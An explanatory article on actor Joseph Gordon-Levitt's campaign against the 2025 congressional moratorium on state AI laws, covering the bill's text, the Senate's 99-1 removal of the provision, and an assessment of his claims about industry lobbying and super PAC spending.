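# Joseph Gordon-Levitt's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

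## The proposed ten-year ban and the 99–1 vote that removed it

Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an American actor and filmmaker, spoke out in 2025 against a proposal in the US Congress to bar states from enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill in May, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. When the idea came back that November, Gordon-Levitt posted a video asking people to contact their representatives.

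Most American law aimed specifically at AI comes from the states. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, noted that Congress had legislated on sexually explicit deepfakes but had not taken up a comprehensive AI bill. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, reported that legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. Counts of the laws already in force vary with the definition. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number at nearly 100. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 "automation-related"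 laws that the moratorium would have blocked, including rules for autonomous vehicles.

### Preemption and budget reconciliation

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The power comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, and Congress can use it expressly by passing a statute that bars states from doing something, as the moratorium would have done. The moratorium contained no federal AI rules to replace the state ones, although existing federal law would still have applied to AI companies and Congress could have passed new rules at any time.

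The ban's sponsors put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget reconciliation bill that carried much of President Trump's tax and spending agenda. The Senate can pass a reconciliation bill by simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that don't affect the budget, or whose effect on it is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on which provisions comply, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep one that doesn't.

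The ban on enforcing state AI laws did not itself raise or spend federal money, but section 43201 of the House bill also included a $500 million appropriation for the Department of Commerce to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI. Supporters could therefore present the ban as part of a spending programme, though opponents such as the National Conference of State Legislatures replied that its main effect was to limit state authority.

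### What the House text would have stopped

The U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred states, cities and counties, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. Because the ban covered only enforcement, legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones would have stayed on the books. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, judged in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that states would be unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce.

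The ban would have covered a wide range of technology. It defined an "automated decision system" as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Statistical modelling and data analytics are much older than the chatbots that prompted the debate. In a second paper, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell warned that the same definition in the Senate's draft could reach state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

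The House text exempted laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline permits and procurement in ways that helped its adoption. It also let states keep imposing requirements under generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud, which do not single out AI, if the requirements treated AI systems the same as other systems with "comparable functions". Fees had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and non-AI systems.

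The text was unclear because it joined these conditions with "and". Read literally, it would have required a consumer-protection statute to treat AI equally and also to have the promotion of AI as its main purpose, which almost no such statute has. Frazier and Thierer treated the conditions as separate exemptions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, in effect did the same. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association that also published Andrews's report, he told a House hearing that states would be free to apply their fraud and deception laws as long as those laws did not target AI. That is the more sensible reading, but a company resisting a state lawsuit would have had good reason to argue for the literal one.

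The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), the draft of 11 May, made no exception for criminal law. Before the floor vote, House Republicans exempted any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the change followed consultation with consumer-protection groups and would help protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

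Colorado's AI act, which in mid-2025 was due to take effect the following February, requires developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The moratorium would have barred Colorado from enforcing this duty because it applies specifically to AI systems. The state could still have applied a general anti-discrimination law to a lender that used AI, provided it held lenders without AI to the same standard.

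The moratorium would have affected civil and criminal deepfake laws differently. Montana lets a candidate sue over a deceptive AI-made video that someone distributes without a disclosure within 60 days of an election, and its elections regulator can impose civil penalties. Cantwell listed that law among those that states could no longer enforce. A state that had criminalized distributing sexual deepfakes could still have prosecuted offenders, but in Cantwell's reading the people depicted would have lost any right to sue that the state had given them. The House text supports that reading, since it counts "civil liability" among the requirements a state may not place on AI alone.

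The two sides disagreed about how the moratorium would affect privacy law. Frazier and Thierer expected statutes such as the California Consumer Privacy Act to survive because they apply to any business that handles personal data, and thought only AI-specific additions would fall. Cantwell agreed that privacy statutes would mostly stand, but expected 17 states to lose the power to enforce a consumer's right to opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's finances, health or behaviour. The outcome depends largely on the word "comparable". If nearly all automated profiling counts as an automated decision system, a court would have few systems outside the definition to compare it with. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup (2025) that it was reasonable to think state privacy law would survive but that "we can't count on the fact that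 courts will see it this way".

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The plain ban was unlikely to pass the Byrd rule, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to federal broadband funding. The federal government is distributing $42.45 billion to the states for internet connections through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Roll Call (2025) reported that Cruz's text of 5 June dropped the House's direct prohibition and offered $500 million in new BEAD money for AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI regulations. A later draft renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

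The House version would have bound all fifty states. The Senate version was weaker because it made the moratorium a condition of a grant, which the Byrd rule can allow as a term of the spending but which binds only the states that take the money. The $500 million on offer averaged $10 million a state, and a large state that valued its AI laws could have turned it down. The "patchwork", as supporters called the many differing state laws that a company must follow at once, would then have remained in the states with the most AI laws. Some who favoured the moratorium also disliked the arrangement. The International Center for Law & Economics welcomed a ten-year pause but warned in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium* (2025) that joining two unrelated policies could harm innovation in both fields.

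Opponents believed that the condition reached beyond the new $500 million. Cruz's committee insisted that the pause would apply "if and only if" a state chose to take the new money. *The Senate's AI Pause* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gave the most detailed reply. The draft withheld funds available under "this section", meaning the statute that governs all of BEAD. It also required every state in the programme to certify compliance, and let federal officials withdraw money they had already committed to a state that did not comply. Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. Utah had not yet passed the money on to broadband companies, so on her reading it would have had to stop enforcing that law before it could spend any of its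 allocation, even if it never asked for any of the new money.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, helped the critics' case when he wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", because it could do that only if all fifty states had to comply.

The parliamentarian cleared Cruz's version on 22 June, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), then reportedly advised Cruz on 26 June to rewrite it. A new draft followed the next day. The Center for American Progress thought the new draft fixed nearly every problem it had identified with the existing BEAD money, though one phrase still worried it. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argued that the text as it stood on 30 June would most likely still reach all $42.45 billion. They also pointed out that the pause was worded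 like a prohibition and that no clause made the loss of funds the only penalty. Courts had interpreted similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting companies sue to block state enforcement. An AI company might therefore have been able to enforce the pause in court against a state that had accepted the money, in which case the condition would have worked much like the House's ban for that state.

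### How the provision fell

Cruz had suggested a moratorium at a Senate hearing on 8 May. The House Energy and Commerce Committee took it up the following week, spending about three hours of a nearly 22-hour session on the communications provisions. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that the committee rejected an amendment by its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, to remove the moratorium, and approved those provisions by 29 votes to 24. On 22 May the full House passed the bill by 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated it.

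Some Republican senators objected at once. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that gives people rights over the use of their voice, including simulations of it. Josh Hawley of Missouri promised an amendment to strike the moratorium. Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed it as federal overreach.

On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five. It also listed several kinds of state law as examples of generally applicable law, including laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Such laws could address AI, but only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that this qualification probably undid the exemptions. They argued that the ELVIS Act's burden on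 AI is disproportionate by design because the Act falls almost entirely on AI companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, told Reason that the wider exemption made Blackburn's favoured laws more likely to survive. Both claims could be true, since Chilson was comparing the compromise with the earlier draft, while Arnold and Bullock were asking whether it was enough. Nobody had defined "undue or disproportionate", so the first Tennessee case under the Act would probably have been about what those words meant.

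The deal lasted about a day. Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey, a fellow Democrat from Massachusetts, filed an amendment on 30 June to remove the moratorium. Late that night, Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to do the same. "This provision could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," Blackburn said. On the Senate floor, she listed bills on online privacy and digital replicas that Congress had failed to pass, and said that states had passed such legislation.

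The vote came during a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before final passage of a reconciliation bill. Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, and within twenty minutes the Senate had adopted Blackburn's amendment by 99 to 1, according to the log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. The amendment struck the entire section, including the $500 million. Shortly after noon, the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog.

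### What 99–1 does and does not show

Cruz voted to remove his own provision, so the 99–1 count can't be read as the number of senators who opposed preemption. The day before the vote, Communications Daily (2025) had reported that Senate Republicans "appeared closer" to keeping a modified moratorium.

Party-line votes that night ended 53 to 47, and Andrews counted four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. If all 47 members on the Democratic side voted to strike it, those four would bring the total to 51. While Blackburn backed the compromise, there were only 50 votes, and an amendment fails on a tie. Her withdrawal from the compromise may well have decided the matter, assuming no other senator was wavering.

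After that the remaining Republicans had little reason to defend it, since voting to keep a provision that was already lost would have put them on record against governors of their own party. Axios reported that Cruz proposed adopting the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how anyone voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. Cruz admitted that many senators "would prefer not to vote" on the question, The Hill reported in an article quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Tillis's vote is hard to interpret as well, since he opposed the budget bill as a whole.

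The amendment's two sponsors did not reject preemption in principle either. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal protections for children and privacy that would override them. Cantwell said the result would help senators work on "a new federal framework". Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that had first approved the moratorium, promised to keep working for preemption. The roll call is good evidence only that, by the morning of 1 July, hardly any senator would publicly defend a moratorium that blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

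### The opposition outside Congress

Organised opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Cantwell's account of the vote, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists among the opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' letter. MeriTalk reported that more than 260 state lawmakers signed another letter, and Inside Privacy noted opposition from legislators in all fifty states. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, as did large companies including Microsoft and Meta, for which it was the top priority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1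 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

On the Senate floor, Cruz blamed China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but left out the Republican officials who had campaigned against the ban, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* (2025) pointed out. The Republican opposition probably hurt him more, because he never had the Democratic votes.

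Child-safety groups ran much of the public campaign. The advocacy group Common Sense Media coordinated a petition with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others that had over 60,000 signatures by 17 June, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators. Common Sense Media cited a poll in which more than four in five voters agreed that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The poll is weaker evidence of public opinion than the figure suggests, because the wording invites agreement and the group that paid for the question was running the campaign.

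The Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of creators' organisations, opposed the moratorium in a letter to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, which The Trichordist published as *@human_artistry Campaign Letter Opposing AI Safe Harbor Moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill*. The campaign objected that the moratorium would put state protections against deepfakes at risk. It also defended state laws that make technology companies disclose what material they used to train their models, such as a California law due to take effect in January 2026. It argued that without this disclosure, artists would find it "difficult or impossible" to prove that a company had used their work.

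## What Gordon-Levitt said against the ban

Gordon-Levitt publicly criticised the moratorium in a short speech in Norway, a week before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. His video asking Americans to contact Congress came after that vote, in November 2025, and was about an attempt to put the ban into a different bill. There is no confirmed video that he made about the moratorium before the vote.

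### From artists' pay to AI law

Like the creators' groups that opposed the moratorium, Gordon-Levitt became interested in AI law because of how companies train their models. They use enormous amounts of writing, images and sound, and he believes that the people who made this material should own it and share in any money it earns. He had followed a similar rule at HITRECORD, an online community he co-founded, whose members build on one another's work and split the proceeds. He wrote a Washington Post article entitled "If artificial intelligence uses your work, it should pay you", according to Project Liberty's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*. He is "not even a little bit" against AI itself, he said in TheWrap's *High Anxiety*. He would apply the same principle of ownership and payment to everyone's data, including what companies collect by tracking people. Lexington Institute's *How Hollywood Threatens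 U.S. AI Supremacy* called this unworkable, since by the same logic a former pupil could sue a yearbook company for printing a photograph without permission or payment. This is a fair objection to a right to payment for all data, though Gordon-Levitt has also said that he doesn't mind others reusing his work unless they make money from it. He turned to legislation because he did not expect AI companies to pay unless the law made them. In a December 2025 newsletter post he promoted California's AB 412, a bill to make AI companies disclose what data they used to build their models. The moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing such a law.

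### The speech before the vote

Gordon-Levitt had supported state AI legislation before Congress took up the moratorium. He and the actor Mark Ruffalo wrote an article for TIME calling California governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of an AI bill a mistake, according to the biography in RadicalxChange's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*.

On 4 June 2025, about two weeks after the House passed the moratorium, Gordon-Levitt spoke at an Axios AI summit in New York. His reported remarks were about paying artists. He imagined YouTube setting a new standard by protecting its creators instead of training AI on their work for nothing, and suggested that other companies might follow if Google, which owns YouTube, did this (Axios, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was the speaker who brought up the ban. Axios reported that she mocked Marjorie Taylor Greene for not knowing it was in the bill.

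Gordon-Levitt spoke about the ban on 24 June in Lillestrøm, Norway, at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. He said many powerful people in the United States thought AI companies "shouldn't be subject to much governance at all". As an example, he described a bill, close to passing in Congress, that would stop states from making "new laws governing this technology" for ten years, according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025* (2025). He did not name the bill, but the description fits only the moratorium.

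His description was not quite accurate, since the House text barred states from enforcing AI laws, old or new, but not from passing them. This barely weakens his point, because a law that a state can't enforce gives people little protection.

He said the thinking behind the bill was to let "business incentives alone" guide AI and to trust a few companies that answer only to their shareholders. He cited social media as evidence that this approach fails. He said governments had left it largely unregulated for twenty years, and that although it had brought benefits, earlier regulation might have reduced some of the harm.

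He then turned to data ownership and told his international audience in Norway that many of the biggest AI companies were "lobbying hard against it". He did not yet accuse the companies of being behind the moratorium, which became his main charge in November, and he did not ask the audience to do anything about the vote in Washington. Digital Watch's *Opening Ceremony* (2025) summarised the speech as a call for stronger AI governance and for people to control their own data.

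Later that day he took part in a half-hour conversation moderated by Chinasa T. Okolo. According to UN Web TV's *Fireside Chat with Joseph Gordon-Levitt* (2025), the conversation was about how AI affects film and creative work, including who owns content and how governments might protect artists.

In July Gordon-Levitt wrote a guest column for The Hollywood Reporter, with a headline accusing President Trump of "groveling before Big Tech" over copyright. He called training AI on people's work without paying them a "clear case of theft", Deseret News (2025) reported. AI companies defend the practice by comparing a model to a person who takes inspiration from a book. Gordon-Levitt replied that the products "are not people" and that the law should not protect their data processing as it protects human work. He later discussed the column with the political writer Matthew Yglesias in Slow Boring's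 *Matt and Joseph Gordon-Levitt on AI and copyright*. Copyright is a matter of federal law and separate from whether states may regulate AI, but he saw the same companies on the other side of both disputes.

### The New York Times video

By September Gordon-Levitt was focusing on children. In an opinion video for The New York Times, he criticised Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised people their own "superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than humans. Gordon-Levitt contrasted this promise with leaked Meta documents on what the company's chatbots could say to young users. According to Deseret News, he read out replies listed as acceptable in the documents. One was a romantic scene with a user who had mentioned being in high school, and another admired the body of a user who said they were eight.

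One of Gordon-Levitt's children was eight, and he said it was "hard to describe how angry this makes me". He called such exchanges "synthetic intimacy" and said nobody yet knew how many children had encountered them.

Meta's documents became Gordon-Levitt's main example of why AI companies need laws. As he presented them, they showed that Meta's own standards permitted unsuitable chatbot replies, which was more damaging than an accidental reply that the company could promise to fix.

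In the video, Gordon-Levitt also said that several large technology companies, including Meta, had launched two super PACs and committed about $200 million to suppressing AI regulation. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. He thought the companies were worried because most Republican and Democratic voters agreed that laws were needed to protect children.

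He asked viewers to tell lawmakers that they wanted guardrails, and not to vote for candidates who took money from these super PACs. Super PACs can't legally give money to candidates, so he presumably meant candidates who benefit from their spending. Deseret News didn't report that he discussed the moratorium in the video, which appeared about two months after the Senate removed the measure.

### The November 2025 video

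The ban returned in November as a possible addition to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US defence policy bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the chamber was "looking at" including it. Trump called on social media for a national standard to replace "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Buckley writes in *Republicans are trying to "sneak" another AI moratorium* that Gordon-Levitt posted a two-minute video on social media the next day, about 19 November.

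He also published the video, with a transcript, in his newsletter, Joe's Journal. In *AI companies are being sneaky*, he began by saying that letting chatbots "prey on kids" was not a matter of national defence, though big AI companies were trying to convince the government that it was. He had been corresponding with people in Washington who worked on the issue, and he admitted he was only now learning what the NDAA was.

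His complaint was partly about procedure. He said the companies wanted to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill after representatives and senators had "all already voted for it". In the text he published with the video, he explained more precisely that the bill had gone through the usual committee and amendment stages but still awaited a final vote.

He used Utah, which he was about to visit, as an example. He praised its governor, Spencer Cox, and the state government for trying to protect children from "predatory AI companies". He said that if the provision became law, Utah would be "SOL", slang for out of luck, and "not allowed to protect its own kids".

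He then explained why he thought the companies wanted the provision: "This is just about money." He argued that laws protecting children, workers or the environment are bad for companies' profits, and that profits are "all they know how to care about".

Gordon-Levitt cited the moratorium's defeat to persuade people that protest could work. He said the companies had tried the same thing in the "Big Beautiful Bill", but the public found out, and the provision was "so unpopular, they had to take it out". Public opposition helped, but his account omits Senator Blackburn's late withdrawal from her compromise with Cruz.

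He asked viewers to call their representatives and senators and tell them "we don't want this AI preemption" in the defence bill. He conceded that this sounded like a cliché but said it was "actually what works", and he ended by swearing at the companies. The accompanying text also urged people to share their outrage and warned that only a few days remained.

Gordon-Levitt did not say how long the new ban would last or which laws it would cover. Buckley wrote that it would last at least ten years, but the Scalise remark he quoted showed only that House leaders were considering the idea. The claim that Utah could not protect its children therefore depended on wording that Gordon-Levitt had not quoted. A ban with the same exemptions as the House's moratorium would have removed some, but not all, of Utah's protections.

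That same month, he made a calmer case in an interview with Jennifer Cunningham, Newsweek's editor-in-chief, at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He said that the US government was trying to stop individual states from making AI laws and called this "completely counterproductive", according to the interview transcript, *Your digital self should belong to you*.

### His argument, step by step

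Gordon-Levitt never set out his whole case in one place. Put together, his statements from June to December 2025 make an argument of six steps:

1. AI companies profit from products that hold people's attention. At a summit in Utah on 2 December, he said that a great way to get someone's attention was to "form a relationship" with them, and that AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, were designed to do this, Deseret News reported. In TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* he asked why companies did not build separate tools for curing diseases or for national security. His answer was that a single product that imitates a person "will make more money".

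2. The companies will not restrain themselves. In Lisbon he said that they "can't", because a business that puts the public good ahead of profit will lose to a competitor that doesn't. He drew this lesson from running HITRECORD after it had taken money from investors. It is a better argument than the one in his November video, since it would hold even if every executive meant well. It is also a change from early June, when he had hoped that Google might set an example for others to follow.

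3. Congress has not acted. He told the Lisbon audience that the dominant attitude in the US government was "we are not going to make any laws about AI". This was an exaggeration, since Congress had legislated on sexually explicit deepfakes, but it had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

4. State law is therefore the check that remains. He pointed out in Lisbon that people could sit in the arena without fearing that something would fall on them because its builders had followed a legal code. The comparison supports regulation in general. His case for state laws in particular depends on the absence of federal ones, and it would be much weaker if Congress passed strong protections of its own.

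5. A ban removes that check. A state such as Utah would lose power over AI companies, and the moratorium had offered no federal AI rules in exchange. Trump's call for a national standard was a possible answer to this point, but a standard would have to contain real protections to replace what the states lost.

6. The companies pay for that result. The two super PACs and their $200 million are his most specific evidence, and he returned to them in October when he accused Newsom of being too scared to sign an AI bill, in TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared'*. But super PACs spend their money on elections. In the November video, where he blamed the companies for the ban itself, he named none of them and gave no figures.

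Gordon-Levitt's objection to a ban does not depend on his claim about AI companies' political spending. If he is right about the companies' incentives and about Congress, a moratorium without federal rules would have left the public with less protection even without that spending. He uses the spending to explain why politicians would support such a ban when, as he believes, most voters want regulation. It also made his appeal to viewers more direct, because they could respond by voting or calling their representatives.

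In Lisbon he also disputed the argument that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. He recalled a private meeting at which a prominent figure from Silicon Valley told a group of film-makers and executives that AI companies had no time to work out how to pay them, because China would win. Gordon-Levitt agreed that democracies should compete with China, but he rejected the comparison with the race to build the atomic bomb. He expected AI to enter the economy gradually, which would leave time to make rules, rather than in a "Hiroshima moment" in which the first country to succeed wins everything.

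The reply depends on his forecast. If one country could quickly gain a decisive lead by using AI, even a modest delay might be harmful. Supporters of a ban would still have to show that state laws, such as those protecting children from chatbots, slow American developers enough to affect the race.

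## How his arguments stand up

Gordon-Levitt was largely right that AI companies wanted the moratorium and paid to promote it, but the super PACs he cited were formed after the Senate removed it. He was wrong to suggest that AI companies don't have to follow any laws. Existing laws do leave gaps, though, and much of the argument over the moratorium was about whether states should fill them.

### Who asked for the moratorium

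Several large companies asked for preemption, meaning that federal law would override state AI laws, before House Republicans wrote the moratorium. In early 2025 the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, a national strategy, and Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compared the replies. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework to replace state AI laws. Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also asked for preemption in some form. The proposal most like the House moratorium came from the trade group TechNet, which suggested a moratorium on state laws about the most advanced models until the country adopted national standards. Amazon complained of a patchwork of laws but did not explicitly ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention it.

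The House text went further than most of these requests, since it covered nearly every kind of AI and offered no national framework, even a voluntary one. A lobbyist told Obsolete that the idea really came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the bigger companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it would look greedy. The lobbyist was anonymous and opposed the moratorium, but the big companies did support it once it was in the bill.

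Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for the moratorium mainly through trade associations. In June, their lobbyists were pressing the Senate to pass it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade group INCOMPAS, lobbied for it on behalf of members that included all four companies. AppleInsider reported that none of the four would comment.

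Support for the moratorium became more public in the last week before the vote. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, shared posts in favour of it, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, urged Republicans to keep it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Microsoft's head of US government affairs warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

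Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the others. He wrote in The New York Times that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" and would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

The clearest example of spending to promote the moratorium itself was a seven-figure advertising campaign by American Edge, a group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars. Nobody can reliably estimate the rest, because US lobbying disclosures give a company's quarterly total and the subjects it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each.

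### The $200 million figure

Gordon-Levitt's figure for the money committed to suppressing AI regulation matched reporting at the time. TelecomLive's *Rise of AI lobby in Silicon Valley* described commitments of "up to $200 million" to two super PACs. Leading the Future had $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. A Meta group for California elections had tens of millions. Jenkins (2025) gave a lower estimate in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*, which counted three super PACs, two of them Meta's, and said their spending "could top $100 million".

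The donors did not keep all of these promises. NOTUS reported from the super PAC's federal filing that Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, $50 million of it from four people: the Brockmans, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans never gave their second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in June 2026 that the super PAC had become a distraction for them.

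Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The filings support a much lower figure. The tracker in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's total at $80.8 million, but this appears to double-count the $5 million that the main super PAC passed to an affiliate. Without the duplicate, the total is about $76 million. Some of the gap between the filings and the claimed $140 million may be money given to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors.

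*Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta put in $65 million and got $25 million back in October 2026. With the $76 million, the total is about $141 million before the refund and $116 million after it. Gordon-Levitt's figure therefore fairly reflected what donors had pledged in September 2025, but traceable donations fell well short of it.

He was less accurate in attributing the money to several large technology companies, as Meta was the only one among the main donors. Most of the rest of the money came from a venture capital firm, its founders and the Brockmans. Brockman said he had donated personally, and OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group" spoke for it. Some OpenAI employees rejected the distinction and criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

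"Suppressing AI regulation" is a critic's description of the super PACs' aims, but a fairly accurate one. Meta said its money would help elect state candidates and fend off state bills it considered poorly crafted, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. On 24 November 2025, a few days after Gordon-Levitt's second video, it began a $10 million campaign to persuade Congress to pass such a policy, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). This is better evidence for his claim in that video than anything he cited in it.

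### Whether money explains the support

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Meta's groups appeared around the same time or later. By then the Senate had already removed the moratorium from the budget bill, so the super PACs can't explain how it got there. Ordinary lobbying and access to the administration are more likely explanations, though they were not enough to keep it in the bill.

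Some supporters of the moratorium had reasons unrelated to campaign money. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, endorsed a moratorium a year after signing his state's AI act, which he said would "create a complex compliance regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. His case is harder to classify because Google and Amazon help fund the institute. Industry money therefore helped to spread his argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. Even Sanders and Schneier's (2025) *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* attributed the proposal to "conservative ideology, cash, and China", not to cash alone.

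The industry's money went to both sides. A rival network called Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months after Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in November (Stan, 2026, *AI super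 PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Gordon-Levitt's claim in November that this was "just about money" plausibly explains why Meta or Andreessen Horowitz wanted preemption, but it does not explain why Polis did. Gordon-Levitt also did not mention in the video that one of the largest AI companies had opposed the moratorium.

### The laws AI companies already follow

Fortune reported that Gordon-Levitt asked at its Brainstorm AI conference in December 2025, "Why should the companies building this technology not have to follow any laws?" He argued that companies should not be left to set their own rules, and said that corporate ethicists had approved features that allowed AI companions to have unsuitable conversations with children.

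Taken literally, the question has a false premise, because general laws already apply to AI. State laws against unfair and deceptive practices apply to a company that misleads customers about its chatbot. Civil rights law forbids lenders to discriminate, whether a person or a program makes the decision. People who suffer harm can sue for negligence or over a defective product, and regulators can order some products off the market. Frazier and Thierer quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The moratorium would have left most of these general laws in place.

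Such laws mostly work after someone has suffered harm and can prove it. They rarely make a developer test a model before releasing it, as the RAISE Act set out to do. They also help little if people don't know that a company has used AI to judge them. A tenant can't easily challenge a discriminatory score she has never heard of. Colorado's act tried to deal with this by giving people some insight into how companies use AI in important decisions.

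Gordon-Levitt's main example, the chatbots that could have romantic conversations with children, falls into another gap. A company that permits such conversations is not necessarily deceiving anyone, and no one has been refused a loan or a job. A state attorney general could argue that the practice is unfair, but would have to persuade a court. A law specifically prohibiting it would be much easier to enforce. According to The National (2026), he has also called for changes to the federal law that protects social media companies from lawsuits over users' posts. It is unclear how far that protection covers a chatbot's replies, since the company's own system writes them.

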